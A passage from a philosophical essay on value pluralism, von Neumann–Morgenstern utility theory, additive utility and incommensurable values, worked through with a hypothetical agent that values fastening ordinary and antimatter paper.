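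A monist can reply that we mistake reliable means for ends. Virtuous people usually make others happy, so we may still prefer the virtuous universe even when Ross stipulates that its people are no happier. The suspicion is reasonable, but Heathwood warns monists to use it carefully, because similar reasoning might explain away all our intuitions about what is good, including the intuition that pleasure is good.

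Isaiah Berlin came to pluralism through politics. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), he insists that liberty is distinct from equality, justice and happiness. A person may be right to give up some freedom to relieve other people's poverty, but they then have less freedom, and Berlin thinks it is confused to say that they have gained freedom of another kind. He also doubts that reason can always settle such conflicts. Blum (2023) objects in *Value Pluralism versus Value Monism* that legislatures weigh liberty against equality all the time and seem to have reasons for what they decide.

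Some pluralists use the *Protagoras* against monism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, David Wiggins and Martha Nussbaum argue that people sometimes choose what they know to be worse, and that this makes sense only if the worse option offers something the better one lacks. Michael Stocker, also a committed pluralist, rejects the argument because being drawn to an option isn't the same as valuing it. A hedonist might know that one evening will be more pleasant and still be drawn to the other because it is unusual.

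### Regretting the right choice

Stocker prefers another argument. In *Plural and Conflicting Values* (1990), he describes a choice between lying on a beach and discussing philosophy. Suppose the beach would make for a better day and you go there. You chose correctly, but you might still regret missing the insight from the discussion. Heathwood contrasts this with a choice between a medium and a large chocolate milkshake. If the large one is better and you get it, it would be silly to pine for the medium one, which contains nothing that the large one doesn't.

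Johnson (1996) sets out the reasoning. It seems irrational to regret doing what was best, because you would be wishing that you had acted irrationally. But the regret makes sense if the option you gave up was good in a different way, since it was then better in that way, though worse overall. If it offered only less of the same good, it wasn't better in any way, so there is nothing to regret. Since such regret is often rational, there must be more than one kind of good.

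Thomas Hurka (1996) believes in several goods himself, but he thinks this argument for them fails because it assumes that in every choice between amounts of one good, the greater amount includes the lesser. Hooker (1996), summarising the point, calls such choices "inclusion cases". If you can give somebody either five or ten units of pleasure, the ten include the five. But if you can give ten units to one person or five to another, the first person's ten don't include the second person's five. A hedonist can give the ten and still regret that the other person got nothing. So regret requires only a different *instance* of a good, not a different kind of good.

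Hurka derives this from a more general view that we should care about each good in proportion to its value, whether or not it exists. We can be pleased about two existing goods without first checking that they are of different kinds, and Hurka sees no reason why regret for a good that doesn't exist should be different.

We can test this on the two kinds of clip. Suppose an agent with U = *m* + *a* can either fasten 100 sheets or take another option worth 60 to it, and it fastens the sheets. We can check whether it has missed anything by asking what both options together would have been worth.

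| The agent fastens 100 ordinary sheets instead of... | Chosen option | Other option | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| only 60 of the same sheets | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| 60 ordinary sheets in another drawer | 100 | 60 | 160 |
| 60 antimatter sheets | 100 | 60 | 160 |
| playing a song, if it also valued songs and rated this one at 60 | 100 | 60 | 160 |

In the first row, the agent has missed nothing. In the others, it would have liked the second option as well, and by the same amount whether that option was more of its usual paper, antimatter paper or a song. Its regret would therefore reveal that it had missed a separate thing that it valued, but not how many *kinds* of thing it valued. (A machine might feel no regret at all. It would still accept an offer to have the other 60 sheets fastened too, which is perhaps the nearest it gets.)

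In his reply, Stocker (1996) agrees that we can regret leaving the second person with nothing, but says this is because each person matters separately, which is already a kind of pluralism. A parent who spends most of their free time with a sick child can rationally regret having less time for the child's brother. A difference of place alone wouldn't be enough for rational regret. Stocker doesn't see how he could regret watching *Fargo* at the 68th Street cinema rather than having exactly the same pleasure at the one on 83rd Street.

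Sheets of paper seem more like cinemas than like children, since the agent would happily exchange one fastened sheet for another. But once Stocker has seen the film, he has little to gain by going to the other cinema, whereas the agent's second stack is still loose. So the cinema case is closer to the milkshakes than it first appears.

Elinor Mason, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, has another objection to Hurka. For a hedonist, pleasure matters morally no matter whose it is. We may feel sorry for a particular person who missed out, but no moral value has been lost, because there is more pleasure than there would otherwise have been. By the same reasoning, an agent that fastens 100 sheets of paper has nothing to regret about the other 60. Yet those 60 sheets are loose, and the agent wants paper fastened. The disagreement is about whether a larger gain elsewhere cancels a loss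 or merely outweighs it. Hurka accuses Stocker of begging this question, and it is hard to see how either could settle it in terms the other would accept.

Even if the larger gain did cancel the loss, positing two goods might not explain the regret. Suppose that pleasure and understanding both make your day go better. The day at the beach then contains more of whatever makes days go well, so a pluralist has as much trouble as a monist explaining what is missing. Heathwood notes that some pluralists therefore adopt the more radical view that understanding has its own kind of goodness, which no amount of pleasure supplies. That is a strong conclusion to draw from some regret about a day at the beach.

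### Is a covering value another good?

Suppose there are several goods and we sometimes compare them. Ruth Chang says in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* that we always compare things in some respect. A stick may be longer or heavier than a billiard ball, but it can't simply be greater. Cheese is better than chalk in taste. When we compare how good things are, Chang calls this respect the covering value.

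Blum explains the idea with Chang's example of a philosophy department choosing between two candidates. One is highly original but knows little about the history of philosophy, while the other is completely unoriginal and has a slightly better sense of history. The department should hire the first because that candidate has more philosophical talent. Talent is the covering value, and originality and a sense of history are its parts. Chang thinks we compare justice with mercy in the same way, except that we have no word for the value that covers them.

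If the department gave marks for originality, historical sense and clarity, and then added marks for philosophical talent, it would be counting the same merits twice. A monist might still hope that talent could replace the goods it covers. Whether it can depends on whether talent explains why those goods are valuable or they explain why talent is. Talent is the more basic good if originality and the rest are good in a philosopher only because they contribute to it. But if talent is good only because they are, then "talent" is a convenient word for all of them together, and pluralism still stands.

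Blum presses the pluralist further by asking why the department should look for philosophical talent rather than musical talent. Presumably it should because that is best all things considered, but this seems to invoke a still wider covering value. If we keep asking such questions, we may arrive at one value that covers all the others, which sounds like monism again. Chang doubts that covering values form a single structure of this kind. "Best all things considered" may also only report a verdict. If you say that the beach was best all things considered, you aren't naming another attraction besides the sun and the sand.

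Pluralists must also explain how much each part of a covering value should count. A martini recipe fixes the proportions of gin and vermouth, but the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that a covering value can't work this way, because merely stipulating the weights wouldn't explain why originality matters more than history. In earlier work, Chang answers that "what matters" in a choice has some content beyond the values at stake and the circumstances. This creates a problem for pluralists, because the more content a covering value has, the better it explains the weights, but the more it resembles a further good. In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, Chang leaves open how the values behind a comparison are related, and allows that they might just be several values taken together.

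The thin version is enough for an agent with U = *m* + 5*a*. The agent ranks options by their score, but it wants fastened paper rather than a high score, so its covering value is only a name for the comparison.

### Are the two kinds of clip two goods?

Heathwood's question about what makes things good also applies to clips. Suppose an agent values both steel and antimatter clips, and we ask it what is good about an antimatter clip holding antimatter paper. If it answers "it's fastening paper", and says the same of a steel clip, it has one good with two kinds of instance, and the material is irrelevant. If it values ordinary bundles of paper because they are ordinary, and separately likes antimatter ones, it has two goods.

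We can't tell from U = *m* + *a* which of these agents we have. They behave identically as long as there are only two kinds of paper. But if they come across sheets made of a third substance, the agent with one good already has a reason to fasten them, while the agent with two goods would first have to acquire a third good.

The answer is less clear when the kinds count unequally, as in U = *m* + 5*a*. Stocker thinks a theory is pluralistic if it weights the same amount of a good differently depending on whose it is, and by similar reasoning he might count two goods here. Hurka would ask only whether a single explanation covers why both kinds of bundle are good. An old version of this dispute concerns Mill, who thought that intellectual pleasures were more valuable than equally intense bodily ones. Some readers take him to believe in two goods, but Heathwood leans towards calling him a monist,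 because on Mill's view both are good because they are pleasures.

Whether the bundles help each other doesn't affect how many goods there are. Two ordinary bundles in locked drawers on different continents have no instrumental link, but nobody would call them two goods. Knowledge and pleasure often lead to each other, but they may still be two goods.

### Frankena's list

Frankena listed things that many people and cultures seem to value for their own sake, and they are much more varied than two kinds of paper. The list includes life, health, pleasure, truth, beauty, virtue, love, fairness, power, self-expression, freedom, peace, adventure and a good reputation, and it ends with "etc."

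Yudkowsky uses the list to support what he calls the complexity of value, the thesis that human values have no short description. The argument, as LessWrong's wiki presents it, is that the desire to survive explains many things people do, such as eating and locking their doors, but people don't *just* want to survive, and no other single desire accounts for the rest. The entry's tentative explanation is that natural selection gave our ancestors various drives because these helped them reproduce, but the drives now operate whether or not they still help, so we shouldn't expect them to share a single aim.

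Yudkowsky adds that leaving out just one value could ruin the rest. If powerful machines preserved everything people care about except novelty, they might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever. That future would contain plenty of pleasure, but the pleasure wouldn't make up for the missing variety. The example illustrates what it means for values not to reduce to one another.

The length of the list doesn't refute monism, however. A hedonist can accept every item and say that each is good because it is pleasant. Yudkowsky's thesis is about what people value, and people might value many things for their own sake even if only one of them were good. Conversely, an agent that wants only fastened paper has just one basic value, but that doesn't make fastened paper the only good.

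### Which candidates should a pluralist accept?

Nothing on Frankena's list has to help bring about anything else on it. A pluralist can value both beauty and fairness even if neither promotes the other. So a pluralist can't reject antimatter paper just because it is unconnected to everything else they value. But they don't have to accept it either, since believing in several goods doesn't commit them to counting everything as a good.

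Ross's comparison of universes offers a way to decide. Suppose two universes contain the same amounts of pleasure, virtue, knowledge and justice, but a million antimatter sheets are fastened in one and loose in the other. Most people would probably think neither universe was better, and they would say the same if the sheets were ordinary paper. An agent with U = *m* would agree with them about the antimatter sheets, but would think one universe was better if the sheets were ordinary paper.

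A pluralist should also check whether the goods already on the list cover a proposed new one. Ross leaves aesthetic enjoyment off his list because he thinks it is a blend of pleasure and insight into the object, both of which he has already counted. If an agent valued neatness and liked antimatter bundles only for their neat edges, adding the bundles to its list would count the same thing twice. As Hooker describes Hurka's similarly restrained view, there might be five, twelve or even twenty basic goods, but not an immense number, because a shorter list explains our regrets just as well.

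Monists commonly object to any such list by asking why it contains these goods and no others. If a pluralist can say what friendship has that antimatter paper lacks, that feature looks like the one thing that makes everything on the list good. If they can't, the list looks arbitrary. The first part of this objection rests on confusing a test with an explanation. Ross's universes may help us find out that virtue is good, but they don't *make* it good, just as a thermometer doesn't make water hot. The second part has more force, since a theory that leaves less unexplained is more likely to be true, other things being equal. But Heathwood points out that monists face a similar question. A hedonist also has to explain why pleasure is on the list and everything else, including fastened paper, isn't.

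## Can one utility function hold values that have nothing to do with each other?

In modern decision theory, the numbers in a formula like U = *m* + 5*a* come from the agent's preferences. Their source matters because a pluralist who counts pleasure and knowledge as separate goods may suspect that the single total measures something both goods contain, which would be monism again.

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard account in 1944. Their theorem is about preferences among lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with only one prize. Write A ≽ B when the agent likes A at least as much as B, A ~ B when it is indifferent, and *p*A + (1 − *p*)B for the lottery that gives A with probability *p* and otherwise B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*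 lists four axioms, which in this notation come to:

- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then for some *p*, *p*A + (1 − *p*)C ~ B.
- Independence: for any C and any *p* above zero, A ≽ B exactly when *p*A + (1 − *p*)C ≽ *p*B + (1 − *p*)C.

Continuity means that some gamble between the best and worst of three options is exactly as good as the middle one. Independence means that if two lotteries offer the same chance of the same prize, the agent can ignore that prize when comparing them.

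By the theorem, preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if some function *u* gives each outcome a number such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected *u*.

### From preferences to numbers

An agent ranks four possible outcomes for a stack of ordinary paper and a stack of antimatter paper. From best to worst, they are both stacks fastened, only the ordinary stack, only the antimatter stack, and neither. We can set the utility of "both" to 1 and the utility of "neither" to 0.

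Now suppose the agent can either have only the ordinary stack fastened for certain or take a gamble that gives "both" with probability *p* and otherwise "neither". It takes the gamble if *p* is close to 1 and the certain option if *p* is close to 0. Suppose it is indifferent when *p* is 0.7, so the utility of "only ordinary" is 0.7. Suppose the same procedure gives 0.3 for "only antimatter".

These four numbers are enough to rank every lottery over the four outcomes. For example, a lottery might give an even chance of "only ordinary" and "only antimatter". By independence, we can replace each prize with the gamble between "both" and "neither" that the agent likes equally well. The chance of "both" is then ½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.5, and the remaining chance is of "neither". We can reduce any lottery in this way to a single chance of the best outcome, and that chance is the lottery's expected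 utility.

The 0 and 1 at the ends of the scale are arbitrary. If *u* represents an agent's preferences, so does *x*·*u* + *y* for any positive *x* and any *y*. We could give the four outcomes utilities of 100, 70, 30 and 0, or add a thousand to each, and the agent would make the same choices.

We can't change the numbers however we like, though, even if we keep their order, because the change can affect which choice has the higher expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. If being dry without an umbrella is worth 10, being dry with one is worth 5, and being wet is worth 0, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If we change those values to 8, 4 and 2, taking it has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has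 4.4.

The ratio between differences in utility is the same on every permitted scale. Going from "neither" to "only ordinary" is always worth 7/3 as much as going from "neither" to "only antimatter". So an exchange rate between two goods can be a real feature of an agent's preferences, even though the number assigned to either good on its own is not.

### Why utility isn't a further good

Pluralists are suspicious of utility functions partly because of the history of the word "utility". Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick used it for pleasure or happiness, and a person who maximises utility in that sense does pursue one good. Contemporary decision theorists usually use the word only for a measure of preference. John Broome uses the same mathematics to represent which outcomes are objectively better, whatever anyone prefers.

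Utility in the modern sense can't be a substance that the agent is trying to collect, because we can rescale it freely. Multiplying every utility by a thousand gives the agent no more of anything it wants, whereas a hedonist would notice a thousandfold increase in pleasure.

*VNM expected utility theory*, a post about how people misuse the theorem, warns that utilities measure the value of outcomes, not of items. An antimatter clip has no utility by itself, because the function ranks whole worlds that contain the clip. The post also argues that nobody can sacrifice VNM utility for the sake of others. An agent that leaves its own paper loose so that a stranger's gets fastened may give up paper, comfort or money, but if it prefers the result, the result has higher utility for that agent.

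The axioms don't restrict what an outcome may contain. Its parts don't have to cause one another or share a feature that makes them good. One utility function can cover songs, friendships and the number of apples on a table, as long as the agent can rank the combinations and the gambles between them. A hedonist and a pluralist could even have the same utility function, if the pluralist happened to rank every gamble as the hedonist does, so we can't use the theorem to tell whether there is one basic good.

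A single utility function requires the agent to rank all combinations of the things it values, which is a lot to ask. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that a rational person must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. If an agent has no view on how two options compare, no single function of the kind von Neumann and Morgenstern describe can represent its preferences.

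The recipe runs into a different problem when our agent values how far another agent gets what it wants. Suppose U = *m* + *j*·*s*, where *s* measures the other agent's success and *j* is the weight our agent gives it. If *s* is the other agent's own utility function, multiplying it by ten changes nothing about that agent, but *j* must then be a tenth as large to keep our agent's preferences the same. So *j* has no meaning until somebody fixes a scale for *s*, and the other agent's preferences don't determine one. *VNM expected utility theory* suggests giving each person's utilities the same average and spread when a group adds them up to make decisions, but it says this is a way to share power over the decisions, which isn't the same as sharing well-being.

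### Absolute priority

Even an agent that can compare all its options may have no utility function. The agent that uses antimatter paper only to break ties is an example. It prefers one ordinary bundle to a million antimatter bundles, and a million antimatter bundles to nothing. Continuity requires some gamble between one ordinary bundle and nothing to be exactly as good as the million antimatter bundles. No such gamble exists, because the agent prefers any chance of the ordinary bundle, however small, to the antimatter bundles, and a gamble with zero chance of it is the same as getting nothing, which the agent likes less.

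This agent can rank any two options, and its preferences aren't circular, but it can't put both goods on one numerical scale. *VNM expected utility theory* describes the alternative, which Melvin Hausner worked out in 1952. The agent has an ordered list of utility functions and uses the second only to break ties in the first. The post's example is a person who prefers green socks to red ones but wouldn't accept any reduction in their chance of immortality to get them.

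In practice, the second function would rarely affect a choice. Almost every action has some tiny effect on the chance of immortality, so a person who gave immortality absolute priority would have to keep thinking about that effect and would never get to consider sock colour. In the post's example, the tie-breaker matters when somebody has to bid on socks before an online auction closes and can't tell in time which colour is better for living forever.

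Many people who believe they have absolute priorities behave as if they don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia observes that people say they would never risk their life for $10, but then cross the road to pick up a $10 bill.

### When the values simply add

The theorem gives each outcome a number but doesn't say that the number is a sum. For U = *f*(*m*) + *g*(*a*), where *f* depends only on ordinary paper and *g* only on antimatter paper, an agent's preferences must pass a further test. Offer it two gambles:

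- an even chance of both stacks fastened or neither
- an even chance of only the ordinary stack fastened or only the antimatter one

In both gambles, each stack has a 50% chance of being fastened. The gambles differ only in whether the successes occur together. If the agent's values add, it is indifferent between them.

The decision theorist Peter Fishburn proved the converse. If an agent is indifferent between all suitable pairs of gambles like these, its utility function is a sum with one term for each good. The result holds for any number of goods of any kind.

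For two goods the proof is short. Pick a starting point (*m*₀, *a*₀) and set its utility to zero. The agent is indifferent between an even chance of (*m*, *a*) or (*m*₀, *a*₀) and an even chance of (*m*, *a*₀) or (*m*₀, *a*). Equal expected utilities, multiplied by two, give

U(*m*, *a*) + 0 = U(*m*, *a*₀) + U(*m*₀, *a*).

The first term on the right depends only on *m* and the second only on *a*, so we can call them *f*(*m*) and *g*(*a*).

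The agent that gave its stacks 0.7 and 0.3 passes the test, because either gamble is worth 0.5. If it had given "only antimatter" 0.2 instead, the first gamble would still be worth 0.5 but the second only 0.45, so it would prefer the gamble that gives both stacks or neither. That agent fails the test but still satisfies all four axioms, so the independence axiom isn't the same as this test. The axiom is about prizes of which only one can come up, while the test is about goods that can exist together.

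Goods with no instrumental link can still fail the test. For example, three agents are considering stacks of 100 sheets, and no stack can affect any other.

| Utility function | Both or neither | One or the other | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| √*m* + √*a* | 10 | 10 | indifferent |
| √(*m* + *a*) | 7.1 | 10 | one or the other |
| *m* + *a* + *m*·*a*/100 | 150 | 100 | both or neither |

The second agent wants paper of either kind fastened and cares less about each additional sheet. Once the ordinary stack is fastened, the antimatter stack matters less to it, even though the steel clips don't affect the antimatter paper. The third agent prefers the two collections to grow together, as a collector might want a pair of vases more than twice as much as either vase alone.

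The reverse can also happen. Suppose a rich admirer pays for an antimatter bundle whenever the agent fastens an ordinary one. The two goods now have a strong instrumental link, but the agent's utility function may still be *m* + *a*. In Yudkowsky's terms, the link belongs to P, the agent's beliefs, while the test concerns U, its utility function.

If an agent fails the test, its utility function need not be a shapeless table of numbers. *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* derives more general formulas from a weaker condition and treats the sum as a special case. The condition is that the agent's preferences among gambles on one good don't depend on how much it has of the other. If this is true in both directions, then, with *f* and *g* set to zero at the starting point,

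U = *f*(*m*) + *g*(*a*) + *c*·*f*(*m*)·*g*(*a*).

A positive *c* means the agent prefers to get the goods together, and a negative *c* means it prefers to spread them out. The third agent in the table has *c* = 1/100. The formula doesn't cover the second agent, because a full antimatter stack makes that agent less cautious when it gambles with ordinary paper.

### Dividing the energy

Now suppose that the agent's total utility is the sum of the utilities it gets from each value. How much it has to know about the rate at which it would trade one value for another depends on the resources it has.

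An agent doesn't need to compare two values if each draws on its own resources. Suppose the agent has 100 units of energy at home, which it can't send anywhere, and 100 units at a distant antimatter site, which it can't bring back. As before, an ordinary bundle takes 1 unit and an antimatter bundle takes 4. The agent should fasten 100 ordinary bundles and 25 antimatter ones. Every other plan gives it less of one kind and no more of the other, so this plan is best for *m* + *a*, for *m* + 1,000*a* and for any other sum in which both kinds count positively.

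If all the energy comes from a single store of 100 units, the agent must again divide it between the two kinds of paper. With U = *m* + *k*·*a*, a unit of energy yields 1 unit of utility at home and *k*/4 at the distant site. The agent fastens only ordinary paper if *k* is below 4 and only antimatter paper if *k* is above 4. If *k* is exactly 4, the exchange rate equals the ratio of the energy requirements, so every way of dividing the energy is equally good.

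So a small change in values, from *k* = 3.9 to *k* = 4.1, reverses what the agent does. An agent with fifty linear goals like these would normally spend its whole budget on one of them, and an observer might wrongly conclude that it cared about nothing else.

People rarely behave like this, partly because the more they have of a good, the less an additional amount tends to matter to them. Daniel Bernoulli made this point about money in 1738. Paying 9,000 ducats for an even chance of winning 20,000 can make sense for a rich man but not for a pauper.

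A square root has this property. An agent with U = √*m* + √*a* values 25 certain ordinary bundles as much as an even chance of 100 or none, because √25 is half of √100. To find how it should divide its 100 units, compare what a little more energy would do in each place. When the agent already has *m* ordinary bundles, an additional unit spent on them adds about 1/(2√*m*). A unit spent on antimatter paper adds about 1/(8√*a*), since it buys only a quarter of a bundle. If these amounts differed, the agent could gain by moving energy from one use to the other, so at the best plan they are equal:

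1/(2√*m*) = 1/(8√*a*), which means *m* = 16*a*.

The budget is *m* + 4*a* = 100. Substituting 16*a* for *m* gives 20*a* = 100, so the agent fastens 5 antimatter bundles and 80 ordinary ones. This scores about 11.2, compared with 10 if it spends everything on ordinary paper and 5 if it spends everything on antimatter.

Now give √*a* a weight *w*, so that U = √*m* + *w*√*a*. The same calculation gives the following plans.

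| Weight *w* | Ordinary bundles | Antimatter bundles | Energy spent on antimatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 94.1 | 1.5 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 80 | 5 | 20 |
| 2 | 50 | 12.5 | 50 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 80 |

Doubling the weight from 1 to 2 moves 30 units of energy to the distant site. Doubling both terms, to 2√*m* + 2√*a*, would move none, because that only changes the scale of the utility function.

### Where the weights come from

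An agent needs a common scale once a single choice affects both of its goals. This usually happens because the goals share a budget, but it can happen without one. Imagine a switch that uses no energy, fastens 10 ordinary sheets and shakes 3 antimatter sheets loose. If U = *m* + *k*·*a*, where *k* is the exchange rate, the agent should flip the switch if *k* is less than 10/3. It doesn't need to know *k* exactly, only whether it is below 10/3. An agent with a vague idea of its exchange rate can therefore settle many choices, but not the rest.

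The theorem doesn't help choose the weights. An agent with *w* = ½ and an agent with *w* = 4 both satisfy every axiom, and they will divide the same energy in very different ways. The axioms constrain how an agent's choices must fit together given some weights, but they can't show that those weights are wrong.

The weight *w* depends on the units, so *w* = 1 is not a neutral setting. If the agent counted antimatter paper in quarter-bundles, it would have four times as many of them, and the preferences that we wrote as √*m* + √*a* would need a weight of ½ on the new square root, even though the agent's preferences were the same. Somebody who wants to treat the two kinds equally has to say whether they mean equally per sheet, per unit of energy, or perhaps per clip.

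Experience over many choices might supply the weights. Readers discussing the essay *On expected utility part 1 skyscrapers and madmen* debate a similar idea. One view is that the shape of a utility function comes from the agent's preferences, not from the arguments for maximising expected utility. A reader objects that this holds only for arguments based on theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's. The reader argues that if someone chooses between the same money gambles an enormous number of times and wants to end up richer, then by the law of large numbers they should take the gamble with the highest average payout each time, however curved their utility function is.

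That is a fair point about money, where there is only one thing to average, but it doesn't apply to the exchange rate between two goods. Suppose one policy yields an average of 8 ordinary bundles and 1 antimatter bundle per round, and another yields 5 and 2. After a thousand rounds, the agent can expect about 8,000 and 1,000 from the first policy, or 5,000 and 2,000 from the second. Repetition has removed most of the luck, but the agent still has to decide which mixture it prefers.

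### Does a function fitted to choices explain anything?

If we build a utility function from an agent's preferences, citing the function to explain those preferences seems empty. For example, we say that the agent fastened 80 ordinary bundles and 5 antimatter ones because this maximises √*m* + √*a*, but our evidence that this is its function is that it fastened those numbers of bundles.

The charge would be fair if we looked at only one choice. Many functions fit the plan of 80 and 5, but they imply different next choices. Suppose the energy needed for an antimatter bundle falls from 4 units to 1.

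| Utility function | Best plan when antimatter takes 4 units | Best plan when it takes 1 unit |
|---|---|---|
| √*m* + √*a* | 80 and 5 | 50 and 50 |
| 0.8 ln *m* + 0.2 ln *a* | 80 and 5 | 80 and 20 |
| *m* + 4*a* | any split, including 80 and 5 | 0 and 100 |

If the agent now fastens 80 ordinary bundles and 20 antimatter ones, the square-root and linear utility functions are both wrong. If a function still fits the agent's choices after a series of such changes, we have learned something that we couldn't have learned from the first plan.

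The claim that an agent's values add can also turn out false. Adams and Fagot's *A Model of Riskless Choice* gives a procedure for deciding whether any finite set of observations is compatible with additive utility. For example, additivity fails if an agent wants the ordinary stack fastened while the antimatter stack is loose, but wants the ordinary stack loose once the antimatter stack is fastened. No additive utility function can fit both preferences, because its term for the ordinary stack would have to be both higher and lower when that stack is fastened than when it is loose.

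However, choices without risk reveal less than gambles do. An agent with U = (√*m* + √*a*)² also chooses 80 and 5, and makes the same choice as the agent in the table's first row for every budget, because squaring positive numbers keeps their order. We can tell the two agents apart only by offering them gambles. For stacks of 100 sheets, the agent with the squared function values an even chance of getting both stacks or neither at 200, and an even chance of getting one or the other at 100.

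A stronger version of the objection is that a defender of the theory can rescue it from any awkward choice by describing the outcomes more finely. *VNM expected utility theory* gives the example of a parent who thinks it equally good for her son or her daughter to get a free car, but would rather toss a coin than hand it to one of them. Her preference violates the independence axiom, which implies that the coin toss is exactly as good as either child getting the car. The obvious repair is to count "my son gets the car after a fair toss" as a different and slightly better outcome than "my son gets the car". But the post points out that this conflicts with the theorem's assumption that the agent doesn't care where the chances come from.

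The economist Maurice Allais published a more famous case in 1953. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second pair is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from each side, so by independence the preference shouldn't switch. Here too we can redescribe the outcomes, and say that winning nothing is worse when you could have had $2,400 for certain, because you regret your choice.

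Both redescriptions are plausible, but if we allow every redescription, no behaviour could ever count against the theory. An agent might give up five ordinary bundles for an antimatter one on Monday, then refuse to give up two for another on Tuesday. It could claim that antimatter bundles made on a Tuesday are a different good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two replies. The first is to restrict how outcomes may be described, either by asking for the simplest description that fits the agent's wider pattern of preferences or by ruling out distinctions that nobody could reasonably care about. The second is to accept that the theory can't fail and use it to organise what we know of an agent's beliefs and desires, which it can do without being true.

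The first reply seems better for this purpose, at least in the version that appeals to simplicity. A special value for Tuesday bundles is worth including if it helps predict what the agent does on other Tuesdays. The version that appeals to reasonable distinctions depends on whether an agent can be wrong to treat Tuesdays differently. Parfit and Street disagree about that, and decision theory can't settle it.

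A utility function may predict an agent's choices well without being what motivates them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection from several philosophers that an agent whose preferences can be represented by a utility function doesn't necessarily have one. The same preferences can be described as maximising expected utility with sensible probabilities, or as failing to maximise it with beliefs that break the laws of probability. In a 2011 paper (abstract on PhilArchive), Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg conclude that theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's can't serve as the foundations of decision theory.

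One response is to look for facts besides the preferences that favour one description. For a machine, the program could supply them. If it computes √*m* + √*a* for each plan and carries out the plan with the highest result, the function is part of what causes its behaviour. Nobody has found such a computation in a person, and for people the function may be only a summary of their preferences. Even a summary can help people check whether their choices are consistent. *Rationality preferences and utility theory* notes that economists' claims about how people choose are often also claims about how they ought to choose, unlike chemists' claims about molecules. A person who finds that no sensible function fits their choices about money and free time has learned that they are treating the same trade differently on different days, and may want to know why.

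The function leaves out the agent's reasons. Franz Dietrich and Christian List have proposed a richer model, in which an agent's preferences depend on the properties it perceives in each option. With that model we could distinguish an agent that likes antimatter bundles for being neat from one that likes them for being antimatter, even if both have the function √*m* + √*a* and divide their energy in the same way.

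## What happens when two values have no exchange rate?

An agent with U = *m* + 5*a* can tell us exactly how much ordinary paper it would leave loose for one more antimatter bundle. Few people could give such a figure for friendship and money, and an agent that has only just heard of antimatter paper may not have one either. (Suppose from here on that every clip in use holds one bundle, so that we can count clips instead of bundles.)

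Chang (2013) writes in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* that philosophers have used "incommensurable" for a "jumble of loosely related ideas". The mildest is that two things lack a common unit. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, someone finds oatmeal clearly better than cereal for breakfast but can't say how much better. Our agent might likewise rank having the ordinary stack fastened above having the antimatter stack fastened, without being able to say by how much. But if it also ranked every gamble over the stacks and satisfied von Neumann and Morgenstern's other axioms, it would have a scale. So an agent with a ranking but no unit has probably left some gambles unranked.

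Another idea is that one value always outranks another. James Griffin calls it "trumping" when any amount of one thing, however small, is better than any amount of another. This can sound as though no single scale could hold both, but clips come in whole numbers, and an agent could have

U = *m* + *a*/(*a* + 1).

The second term never reaches 1, so this agent prefers one more ordinary clip to any number of antimatter clips. It still has a utility function of the usual kind, so it weighs the two kinds of clip against each other when outcomes are uncertain. For example, it prefers a thousand antimatter clips, worth about 0.999, to a 50% chance of one ordinary clip, worth 0.5.

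Two options are incomparable when neither is better and they aren't equally good. (The Stanford Encyclopedia calls such options "incommensurable" and keeps "incomparable" for a narrower class.) An agent that finds two options incomparable has incomplete preferences, because it doesn't rank them, even as equal. Not caring about something is different. An agent with U = *m* ignores antimatter clips, but it can still rank any two outcomes by counting the ordinary ones.

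### One more clip

One way to test whether two options are incomparable or merely equal is to improve one of them slightly. Joseph Raz gave an example in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). A person can have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the two were exactly equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one. That seems wrong, so they aren't equally good. Chang named this the small-improvement argument.

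Here is a version with clips:

- 19 ordinary clips are neither better nor worse than 10 antimatter clips.
- 20 ordinary clips are better than 19.
- 20 ordinary clips are not better than 10 antimatter clips.

If 19 ordinary clips and 10 antimatter clips were equally good, anything better than the 19 ordinary clips would also be better than the 10 antimatter clips. But 20 ordinary clips are better than 19 without being better than the 10 antimatter clips, so the two options are not equally good.

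Elliott Thornley makes the same contrast with money and heirlooms in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). An agent choosing between two pots of ten dollar bills will take whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But adding a dollar to a Fabergé egg may not make the agent prefer it to a long-lost wedding album. The agent still has to pick one, and may do so at random, but that doesn't make it indifferent.

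Two values can be different or unconnected and still be comparable. Raz describes a more specific source of incomparability, using the example of being offered money to leave your spouse for a month. He thinks that refusing to put such a price on companionship is part of being able to have it. He doesn't mean that companionship is worth more than money, since everyone who chose the money would then be acting against reason. It is hard to see how this could apply to paperclips, because you can put a price on a paperclip and still fasten paper with it.

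Elizabeth Anderson argues more generally that when a comparison would serve no purpose, as with ranking all works of art, there is no truth about which thing is better. Chang replies that we sometimes do have to compare such things, as our agent does once a single choice affects both kinds of clip.

### What the hesitation could mean

The third premise is the most open to question. If someone won't say that 20 ordinary clips are better than 10 antimatter clips, the two options may be incomparable, as Raz believes, but there are other explanations.

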